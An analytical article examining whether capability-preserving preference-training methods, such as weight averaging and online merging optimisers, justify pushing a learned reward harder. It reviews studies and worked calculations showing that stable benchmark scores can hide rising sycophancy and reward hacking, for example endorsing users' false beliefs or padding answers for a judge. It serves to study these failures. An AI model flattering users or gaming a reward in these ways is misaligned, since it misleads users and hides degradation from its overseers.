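# Does preserving a language model's capabilities make it safe to push a learned reward harder?

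## The assumption and the three quantities it runs together

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a close-to-standard sequence of stages for training a language-model assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large amount of text, and acquires most of its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on curated prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to imitate those responses. In preference training, they use comparisons between responses to train the model to produce the kind that people, or an AI judge, prefer.

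Preference training can make a language model worse at things it could do before. Researchers have developed methods that largely preserve those abilities while the model's score from the learned reward continues to rise. Whether these methods make it safe to push that score harder depends on where the score comes from and what the tests of ability can detect.

### How a model learns from preferences

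Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write good responses, which is expensive. For qualities such as tone or caution, there may be no single response worth imitating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual reason for going beyond this method, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example from a public dataset, someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that answer.

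A reward model turns many such choices into a number. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score, r. They fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of one point between two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring one. Only gaps matter, since adding five points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The fit also does not account for why the annotator chose a response. The answer about Ramaphosa was correct, but also longer and more courteous, and the label is the same whichever of these features led the annotator to choose it.

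In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score that training maximises is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true objective, which is what the developers want from the model, such as correct and candid answers, whether or not they can easily measure it.

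Developers rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − (1/η) × KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here p is the trained model and p₀ the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's own responses, in units called nats. At one nat, a typical response from the trained model is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The number η is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. This trade-off has an exact solution,

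p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. At η = 1 the trained model favours that response by 2.7 to 1. At η = 10 it does so by about 22,000 to 1. The gap may reflect merit or a quirk of the reward model; strong pressure amplifies it in the same way.

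Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. One can rearrange the formula so that it expresses the reward through the ratio p/p₀, plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until those ratios predict the annotators' choices. For each pair in which the annotator preferred A to B, they minimise

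−log σ( β [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] ).

The setting β equals 1/η, so a small β means high pressure. DPO still optimizes a learned reward, but that reward is implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

Because a learned reward is an estimate, a model optimised against it can settle on responses that the estimate overrates. Reward hacking, or proxy exploitation, means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective. Padding an answer because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores would be a mild case. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, is another case where it raises the reward.

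### The alignment tax

Preference training can lower a language model's benchmark performance, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked it in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They had the model write several responses to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the model on these responses and repeated the cycle. As the reward rose, the model's translation from French and its reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined too. Lin and colleagues treat these declines as forgetting, in which training for a new goal damages abilities the model already had.

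Capability retention means there is no such loss, so benchmark scores after reward training match those before it. This is hard to achieve without giving up some of the reward. The basic remedies that Lin and colleagues compared reduced the loss but also lowered the reward.

### The assumption in print

In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to increase reward while preserving the model's capabilities. Their optimiser (the rule that converts each training signal into changes in the model's weights) blends every update with the changes that supervised fine-tuning made earlier. The clearest published statement of the assumption is in their conclusion, where they hope the optimiser will let researchers "more boldly pursue reward maximization without concerns about model degradation".

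In context the sentence is fairly modest. Lu and colleagues have in mind the degradation known as the alignment tax: lower scores on public benchmarks, stray switches between languages, and a loss of basic language skill. They don't explicitly claim that their optimiser rules out reward hacking, and it would be unfair to attribute that claim to them.

Readers may take "degradation" in its ordinary sense, which covers any way a model gets worse, and conclude that steady benchmark scores justify pushing the reward harder. Lu and colleagues also expect that pushing harder will produce more helpful, honest and harmless models, but that follows only if the reward keeps tracking those qualities as the pressure increases.

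### Reward, capability and behaviour

The inference conflates three things that developers measure separately. Proxy reward is the score from the reward model or another judge used in its place. Benchmark capability is how well the model does on tests with known answers, which usually don't hint at what the user would like to hear. The rate of unwanted behaviour is how often the model does something its developers don't want, such as endorsing a user's mistake, in situations that invite it. Because these measures use different prompts and scoring rules, any one of them can change while another stays the same.

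In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models, on 2,500 false addition statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With a neutral prompt, every model except the smallest disagreed with the statements close to 100% of the time. When the prompt included a user who agreed with the statement, described in one example as a professor of mathematics, the models tended to agree too. A benchmark of neutral questions would therefore show near-perfect addition for a model that tends to endorse false sums when the user does.

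Wei and colleagues also reduced this behaviour by fine-tuning the models on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion of it. The larger models then rejected the false sums whether or not the user believed them. The fine-tuning changed how often they gave in to the user, but their accuracy on neutral arithmetic was close to perfect both before and after.

The experiment shows that a single model can be both competent and sycophantic. It does not show that pursuing a reward caused the flipping, because Flan-PaLM had been fine-tuned on instructions but had not gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues, who followed three open model families through successive training stages, conclude that sycophancy is typically well established before preference training begins.

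Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found some of that separation inside the network. They used factual questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option, and excluded subjects such as mathematics that mostly need calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the user's opinion entered the computation several layers before the model retrieved its answer, through a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely changed accuracy on the neutral questions. In two other open models, the user's opinion entered through a broader set of heads.

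More recent models vary a great deal on this point. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of them. A simulated student then presented a correct solution and insisted that it was wrong, citing friends, a professor and the answer key. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the student's correct work at rates from 1.6% to 50.0%. The study never had the student ask neutrally about correct work, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault.

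*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has a cleaner layout for its arithmetic test. The model is asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers with no suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion and with a wrong one, and the paper reports a separate figure for each. The correct suggestion is a useful control because a model that contradicted every suggestion would otherwise look independent.

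None of these figures is a proxy reward. A reward model will give the higher reward to the endorsed mistake if it has learned to favour agreement, and to the correction if it has learned to favour accuracy. Neither preference affects how the language model scores when nobody has suggested an answer.

### Why the inference is attractive

Evidence supports the inference, starting with how over-optimised models used to fail. Liu and colleagues list repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the signs of reward hacking, and people can easily see these faults. The damage was also easy to see in the high-pressure runs by Lu and colleagues, who cut β to 0.001 while training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the model lost benchmark performance, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades, fell from about 6.9 to 6.25. Anyone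 watching the benchmarks would have noticed the problem.

With one of the merging optimisers, the model's score stayed above 6.9 at the same setting, and the model kept more of its benchmark performance. This is about as encouraging for the inference as a single comparison can be, because the judge's scores did not fall under much more pressure. However, the judge was not independent of the training signal, since GPT-4 had also ranked the responses in the training data. If the model learned to exploit a preference in those rankings, doing so might also raise its scores from the judge.

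Distance from the reference model is also a plausible cause of both forgetting and reward hacking. Lin and colleagues saw forgetting increase as training went on and the reward rose. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that drifts will produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and that the reward model's scores are least reliable on such responses. Their reasoning is sound, but they do not measure the effect.

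Researchers defend the KL penalty both as a way to preserve language proficiency (Lu and colleagues) and as a guard against exploiting an imperfect reward model (Liu and colleagues). Lin and colleagues found that a larger penalty partly reduced forgetting. If the penalty does both jobs, a method that limits drift might limit both forgetting and reward exploitation. But intact benchmark scores are weak evidence that drift has stayed small, because a method may protect the abilities that benchmarks test and still let the model's behaviour change a lot in other ways.

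There is also direct evidence that more capable models are less likely to go along with false claims. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove subtly false versions of competition theorems. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to produce fewer bogus proofs, with a correlation of −0.62. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false version for 21.5% of the proof problems it had solved and 47.7% of those it had not. A model that loses ability may well become more sycophantic as a result, and preserving its capabilities prevents this. But two models of nearly equal ability could still differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.4% of the original problems and accepted the false versions 70.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 48.2% and accepted them 37.5% of the time.

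### The claim to test

As a working rule for developers, the inference is that pushing the reward harder is safe as long as benchmark scores hold. A fair test compares two versions of the same model that have equal benchmark scores, one of which was trained under more pressure and has a higher proxy reward. The rule predicts that unwanted behaviour is no more common in that version and that it serves the true objective at least as well. A clear counterexample would show that the rule is not a guarantee. Benchmarks could still be partial evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is would be an empirical question.

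This rule is easily confused with a weaker claim, that a good model must retain its capabilities. The weaker claim is much easier to accept, and the addition experiment supports it. After the fine-tuning that stopped the larger Flan-PaLM models from agreeing with false sums, the smallest one agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too small to tell true claims from false ones, and a model that cannot add can't reliably correct a user's addition. The weaker claim gives a developer good reason to reject a training run that damages the model, but only the original rule would justify raising η because the benchmarks are intact.

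## What studies of capability-preserving training measured

In the studies that introduced capability-preserving methods, researchers trained the same model in several ways and compared the resulting models' reward and benchmark performance. This was close to a fair test of the rule, but the researchers did not measure how often the models misbehaved, except in one study where they counted replies that slipped into the wrong language.

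### Mixing in pre-training data

The oldest of these methods keeps some pre-training text in the mix during reward training. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 and which preceded ChatGPT, is the usual example. As Lin and colleagues recount, its developers saw a significant alignment tax and tried to reduce it this way. Researchers call the technique experience replay. The training algorithm maximises

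average reward + λ × average log p(pre-training text),

where λ sets how much the old text counts. The second term falls whenever the model gets worse at predicting that text, so an update that raises the reward by damaging the model's French is penalised for the damage, provided there is enough French in the sample.

Lin and colleagues could test replaying pre-training data because OpenLLaMA-3B's is public. They varied the amount of replayed text from a quarter to four times the amount of reward-training data. Replay did better than their preferred method, weight averaging, on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suspect that the replayed sample was too small. Even the largest replay set held a tiny fraction of the 1.2 trillion tokens the model had seen in pre-training, so it may have included few examples of some abilities.

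### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging needs no extra data and no further training. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before reward training and θ for its weights afterwards, the averaged model is

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ.

Setting α = 0 gives the old model, and α = 1 gives the new one. Values in between give compromises that a developer can choose among after training.

It isn't obvious that the average of two neural networks should work at all. Lin and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a much simpler system, a one-layer classifier. Suppose two models each rely on n features of the input, share n₀ of them, and each feature fails with probability p. If the models do similar tasks, the accuracy of each one grows with (1 − p)√n, while the accuracy of their average grows with

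√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n₀).

When the models use exactly the same features, n₀ equals n and the two expressions are equal, so averaging gains nothing. When they share no features, the averaged model does as well as a single model with twice as many features, because the features are less likely to fail together. The gain disappears for unrelated tasks.

This is an analogy for a language model, but it led to a testable prediction. Different tasks probably use similar features in a network's early layers, so averaging should help most there. Averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers improved both the reward and reading comprehension.

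Averaging the whole network gave less favourable results. In the main experiment, the model went through ten rounds of reward training, each with 2,048 prompts and 32 responses per prompt. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. Averaging had the best trade-off between reward and capabilities in nearly all cases, but like the other methods it gave up some reward.

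The scales of the plots showing these results suggest that the loss of capability varied widely between tests. The axis for common-sense accuracy covers less than two percentage points, while the one for translation runs from 5 to 30 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An average over all the tests would therefore depend heavily on how many of them involved translation.

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with the KL penalty using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaging again gave the better trade-off. But the comparison covers a limited range of optimisation pressure, because when they set the penalty below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest reward. Collapsed models typically began refusing suddenly or left sentences unfinished.

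Their final method lets the averaging ratio differ between the early, middle and late layers, and picks the ratios that maximise reward for a given overall mix. It improved every measure they report for Zephyr-7B-β, an open model that had already gone through DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. But on OpenLLaMA, splitting the network into nine blocks instead of three raised the reward further and lowered reading comprehension. They attribute this to overfitting the reward, which did not measure reading comprehension.

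In their OpenLLaMA experiments, Lin and colleagues used their own reward model both for training and to measure the reward they report. They called the result a "reward-tax trade-off" in the preprint and an "alignment-forgetting trade-off" in the published version. The later name equates reward with alignment. So does their formal set-up, in which they assume a ground-truth reward function and define the goal as maximising it. Reward hacking can't occur under that assumption, because any gain in reward counts as an improvement. For Zephyr, they also used PairRM, a separate open preference model, and saw similar trends across layers. The trends are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one reward model, but two preference models can share a bias.

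### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues start from a weakness of averaging once, after training. They tried three ways of doing this on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three kept the benchmark average close to AdamW's or above it, but lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score below the reference model's, so the model lost everything it had gained on that test from preference training. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the win rate after a correction for length.

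Their optimiser merges at every step instead. It needs one quantity in advance, τ, which is the difference between the reference model's weights and the weights after pre-training. In most cases this is the change that supervised fine-tuning made. At each step, the ordinary optimiser proposes an update Δθ that fits the preferences better. The merging optimiser thins out both Δθ and τ at random, keeping each entry with probability p and setting the others to zero. It then adds a weighted mix of the two to the current weights:

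θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) F(Δθ) + α F(τ).

F is the random thinning and α is the merging weight, which is separate from the α used in averaging. This version is called OnDARE. A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones, and when the two changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only the larger change. Training stayed stable even when the optimiser discarded 99.95% of each update.

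Suppose supervised fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.02. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the value Lu and colleagues found best for benchmark scores, the last term adds 10⁻⁸ to that weight at each step, unless the thinning removes the addition. AdamW's updates are roughly as large as the learning rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, one of those they tried, the addition would be about a hundredth of the update, but always in the same direction.

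The reference model already contains all of τ, so adding more moves the weights further in the direction of the earlier fine-tuning rather than back to where they were. The push also stays the same size however far the model has drifted, whereas a KL penalty grows with the drift. The formula itself therefore does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change.

### Results on three models

Lu and colleagues used DPO with β = 0.1 to train three models on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 comparisons. The benchmark average covers seven categories of tests, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

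| Model | Version | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Reference | 41.8 | 4.37 | 3.99 |
| | AdamW | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| | OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Reference | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| | AdamW | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| | OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Reference | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| | AdamW | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
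| | OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 24.94 |

OnDARE has the highest score in every column for every model. On LLaMA-3-8B, it beat AdamW by 1.3 points on the benchmark average and by 0.19 on MT-Bench. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 is less certain because the main text reports 1.57 points, while the appendix scores, which the table above uses, show a gain of 0.84 for OnDARE and 1.57 for OnTIES. Someone probably swapped the two figures.

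The judge's scores also vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The difference between two scores varies more, with standard deviations of about 0.07 and 0.7. The MT-Bench gain on LLaMA is well above that noise, the 0.84 gain on AlpacaEval is barely above it, and the gains on the two Qwen models are below it.

There was also very little average benchmark loss to prevent, since plain AdamW matched the reference model's average on the smallest model and exceeded it on the other two. That may be because Lu and colleagues used a moderate KL penalty and searched over six learning rates for AdamW. The main results therefore show that online merging can improve a model whose benchmark average didn't fall under AdamW. The better evidence that it prevents forgetting comes from their runs with a much weaker KL penalty, where AdamW did lose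 benchmark performance.

Scores in some categories fell under AdamW, and OnDARE's effect on them was mixed. The larger Qwen model lost 3.3 points on the test for stray switches between languages, and OnDARE more than reversed the loss. The smaller model lost 3.3 points at calling software functions. With OnDARE it lost 5.0, even though its overall average rose by half a point. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this decline.

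The 1.3-point gain on LLaMA also comes almost entirely from two categories. OnDARE gained 6.6 points on language switching and 3.0 on function calls, while the changes in the other five categories nearly cancel out. The language test has 244 prompts, so 6.6 points amounts to 16 replies. Even if the gain holds up, it is narrower than "higher benchmark performance" suggests.

The results also depended on the preference algorithm. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the larger Qwen model averaged 58.1 on the benchmarks under AdamW and 57.0 under OnDARE, slightly below the reference model. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.06 to 7.09. With KTO, another preference method, OnDARE improved both scores.

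Lu and colleagues also tried merging less often, once every 5 to 200 steps. As merges became less frequent, MT-Bench scores fell clearly and benchmark scores fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for achieving high reward than for preventing forgetting. A developer who uses the optimiser to protect capabilities therefore also makes training more effective at raising the reward.

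### Loosening the restraint

The merging weight α controls how strongly the earlier fine-tuning influences each step. Lu and colleagues varied it between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ and report seven pairs of scores, apparently for the smallest model:

| Row | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 37.2 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 4.37 |
| 4 | 41.8 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 4.76 |
| 6 | 40.1 | 4.79 |
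| 7 | 39.2 | 4.85 |

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. It says MT-Bench scores rise as the merging weight α increases, "due to fewer regularizations being added during training". But it also says that a larger α means stronger regularisation, which agrees with the formula, and that large values make training unstable. Most likely the rows run from the largest α to the smallest, and MT-Bench scores rise as α falls. The arithmetic fits this reading. At α = 10⁻⁴, the extra push on the weight in the earlier example would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per step, twice the size of the ordinary update. A constant push of that size could well wreck a model, and the model in the top row has the lowest possible MT-Bench score.

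The lower half of the table matters most for the rule. After the benchmark average peaked at 41.8, further loosening lowered it by 2.6 points while the MT-Bench score rose by another 0.19. OnDARE beat AdamW on LLaMA by the same 0.19. The judge's score can evidently rise this much whether ability improves or declines.

The sweep also provides some support for the rule. Benchmark scores eventually fell as the restraint was loosened, and a developer who stopped when they began to fall would have chosen the setting where they peaked. A developer relying on the judge alone would have chosen the setting in the last row. The sweep can't show whether anything else had gone wrong by the time the benchmark scores peaked.

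### What the tests could detect

Lu and colleagues used twelve public benchmarks and one test of their own:

| Category | Tests | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, Math401, Math23K | A correct answer |
| Coding | HumanEval, MBPP, DS1000, CodeApex | Code that works at the first attempt |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Meeting instructions that a program can check |
| Reading comprehension | CoQA, DROP | Including the expected keywords |
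| Knowledge | MMLU | A correct answer |
| Agent tasks | NousResearch function-calling sets | A correct function call |
| Language switching | 244 queries, mostly Chinese | A reply entirely in the right language |

None of these tests measures sycophancy or reward hacking, and neither does any test in the appendices. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, although the UltraFeedback data had been cleaned to remove overlap with it.

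The researchers deserve credit for testing for an unwanted behaviour, switching languages partway through a reply, and for collecting the queries themselves. However, this is one of the easiest faults to notice. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2.0 is a different kind of safeguard, which makes padding a less effective way to score well with the judge.

The reading tests, by contrast, can reward longer answers, because they score the share of expected keywords that appear in the reply and don't penalize padding. On the smallest model, OnDARE gained 4.9 points in reading comprehension. This accounts for more than its whole gain on the benchmark average, since the changes in the other categories add up to a small loss. The model may have read better, or longer answers may have raised its score. Lu and colleagues count longer responses as part of the alignment tax but do not report response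 lengths, so their results can't rule out the second explanation.

Lin and colleagues used seven tests, covering common-sense questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. They didn't test for sycophancy or reward hacking either. Both groups set out to study forgetting, and their tests suit that purpose. But apart from language switching, neither study measured how often unwanted behaviour occurs, which a reader would need to know to judge whether pushing the reward harder is safe. This gap isn't evidence that the methods cause harm, and averaging might even undo some unwanted behaviour by restoring part of the old weights.

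### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 assess whole conversations or open-ended replies instead of short answers. But both use GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 had also ranked the training data for the models that Lu and colleagues trained, so the scores are not an independent check on those models.

Suppose GPT-4 scores a response as Q + B, where Q is the quality the developers care about and B is a bias, perhaps towards a confident tone. Training on GPT-4's rankings favours responses with a high Q + B, and GPT-4 uses the same Q + B to judge the trained model. If the score goes up by 0.19, Q could have risen by 0.19, or B could have risen by 0.3 while Q fell by 0.11. Adding more test prompts can't distinguish these cases, because the same bias affects every prompt. The standard deviations reported for the judge can't either, because they measure how much GPT-4's scores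 vary when it repeats a judgment, not how far the scores are from Q.

The scores are still evidence that the model learned GPT-4's preferences well enough to satisfy them on prompts outside the training set, and some of those preferences are surely for better answers. Evidence about Q alone would require a measure that does not share the bias, such as careful human raters or questions with known answers. The benchmarks are a partial check of this kind, and in the sweep over α they moved in the opposite direction to the judge's scores.

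### Calibration

A model's confidence can also become less reliable while its accuracy stays the same. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, two models might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, with one reporting 70% confidence on every question and the other 95%. They get the same benchmark score, but only the first is well calibrated. A user who relies on the second model's confidence will trust many wrong answers.

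This seems to happen in practice. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper about training models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, cites Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that models became overconfident across the board after instruction tuning and count this loss of calibration as part of the alignment tax. They compared a pre-trained model with its instruction-tuned version, so the result does not separate the effect of optimising a learned reward from that of supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change, which is the main reason the finding matters for the rule.

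Their remedy is weight averaging again, this time between the pre-trained model and the instruction-tuned one:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_pretrained + λ θ_tuned.

*EpiCaR* reports that, for some value of λ, the merged model is often more accurate than either of the originals and also recovers much of the lost calibration. This is encouraging for capability-preserving methods because it suggests that averaging can protect calibration even when users select only for accuracy. It does not show whether averaging would also protect against sycophancy, which depends on how a model responds to a user's opinion as well as how sure it is of its own answer.

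Measuring sycophancy requires new test questions, but a developer can measure calibration on the existing benchmarks by recording the model's confidence along with its answers.

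## Why flat benchmark scores do not bound reward hacking

For an idealised form of reward training, we can calculate exactly how the rate of any behaviour changes as training pushes the reward harder. The calculation shows that benchmark accuracy can stay fixed throughout while the model endorses more and more of its users' mistakes. It also helps identify when benchmark scores would give a warning.

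### The model that training aims for

The exact solution to reward maximisation with a KL penalty, given earlier, is the model

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(η r) over the reference model's responses to the prompt x. To see why this is the best model under the penalty, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/η) × [ log(p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + log Z(x) ].

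Putting this expression into the quantity that developers maximise gives, for any candidate model p,

average reward − (1/η) KL(p ‖ p₀) = (1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ p*).

The Z(x) term is the same for every candidate. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best candidate is p* itself.

Papers on this subject use β in opposite ways. In DPO, β is 1/η, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for η itself, so a larger β there means more pressure. Lu and colleagues' main DPO runs, at β = 0.1, correspond to η = 10, and their high-pressure runs, at β = 0.001, correspond to η = 1,000.

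### How the rate of a behaviour changes

Let g equal 1 when a response shows some behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. The average of g is then the rate of the behaviour. Under the trained model, that rate is the reference model's average of g × exp(η r), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the original rate leaves

rate after training − rate before = Cov₀(g, exp(η r)) / Z(x).

Cov₀ is the covariance over the reference model's responses. It is positive when responses that show the behaviour have a larger average weight exp(η r) than responses that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove this identity for any bounded measure of behaviour, and it is exact at any pressure as long as Z(x) is finite.

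For a yes-or-no behaviour, the same result has a simpler form:

odds after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(η r) over the reference responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average over the rest.

If g is correctness on a neutral benchmark question, and the reward model gives right and wrong answers the same distribution of scores, then m₁ equals m₀ and accuracy does not change, however strong the pressure. The reward can still favour another trait on these questions, such as a courteous tone, as long as right and wrong answers are equally courteous.

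Reward models may well fail to separate right from wrong answers on some questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compression of what people value, in which many different behaviours receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one might be such a pair. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates a known consequence of the formula, that two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the two proofs receive equal reward, training therefore does not change how common the valid one is relative to the fabricated one.

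Now let g be agreement with a false belief the user has stated. If the reward model scores agreement higher than correction, m₁ exceeds m₀ and agreement rises. The algebra does not connect this covariance to the one for benchmark accuracy, because each is an average over responses to a different prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose 2% of all prompts state a false belief. The reference model agrees with 30% of these beliefs, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting the user. The model also answers 70% of neutral benchmark questions correctly, but every answer to those questions earns the same reward.

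At η = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.3/0.7 to 2.718 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.16, which is a rate of 54%. The other rows follow in the same way:

| η | Agreement with false beliefs | Benchmark accuracy | KL on a false-belief prompt (nats) | KL averaged over all prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 54% | 70% | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 76% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 96% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.020 |

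By η = 4 the model almost always endorses the user's mistake, but a developer watching the overall figures would see hardly any change. Benchmark accuracy has not fallen, so a capability-preserving method would have no loss to repair. The average KL is only 0.02 nats, and the average reward over all prompts has risen by only 0.013 units.

The same benchmark scores are also compatible with an improvement. If correction earned the extra unit instead, agreement would fall to 14% at η = 1 and below 1% at η = 4, with accuracy still at 70%. Flat scores therefore don't show whether the behaviour has worsened through hacking or improved.

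Developers can produce the same effect without any training. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses from the reference model and return the one with the highest reward. In the example, the chosen response agrees with the user unless all N candidates disagree, so the agreement rate is 1 − 0.7^N. That is 51% for two candidates, 76% for four and 94% for eight. The neutral answers all get the same reward, so choosing among them at random keeps accuracy at 70%. Agreement therefore rises with N even though the model's weights, and so its capabilities, haven't changed.

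The starting rate matters too. Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is close to zero when the reference model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. Capability therefore helps, since a model that knows the answer has less tendency to agree for the reward to amplify. But this protection weakens as pressure grows, because training multiplies the odds of agreement. With the same one-unit bonus, a reference model that agrees once in a thousand prompts would agree about 5% of the time at η = 4 and 96% of the time at η = 10. Real training might not get that far, since the algorithm can only reinforce responses that turn up during training.

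### When prompts share weights

The formula treats each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answer to one question without changing any others. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Li and colleagues studied the effect of sharing weights in a very small transformer that answers 64 single-digit multiplication questions. A program rewarded the right answer to each question and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions had the same rewarded wrong answer.

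Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. If training had followed the formula, that share would have stayed the same. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one question, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64 questions, the share averaged 16.0% over ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. When each question had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many questions shared the wrong answer.

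Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how updates spread across questions. Accepting a wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. This offers some support for pursuing reward harder, because many sound training prompts could suppress an error that a few flawed ones reward.

However, training on a prompt corrects a wrong answer in proportion to how often the model gives that answer to the prompt. Neutral questions contain no user opinion, so training on them probably does little to discourage the model from endorsing one. Prompts where the user is wrong and the reward favours correction would be more likely to help.

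### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

The extra unit of reward for agreement was an assumption in the example. In practice, it comes from the comparisons developers used to fit the reward model. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing responses or two corrections can't by themselves raise the reward for agreement above the reward for correction.

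For a given prompt, their statistic is the average over mixed pairs of

log [ P(annotator prefers agreement) / P(annotator prefers correction) ].

Under the standard reward model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards. So if the model fits the annotators' choices exactly, the statistic equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction. Annotators who choose the agreeing response 73% of the time in every mixed pair produce the one-unit gap in the worked example.

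Much smaller biases are enough at the pressures developers use. If annotators choose agreement 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 units. At η = 10, the setting of Lu and colleagues' main runs, this multiplies the odds by about 7.4, the same factor as a one-unit gap at η = 2. Agreement would rise from 30% to 76% if training reached the ideal solution.

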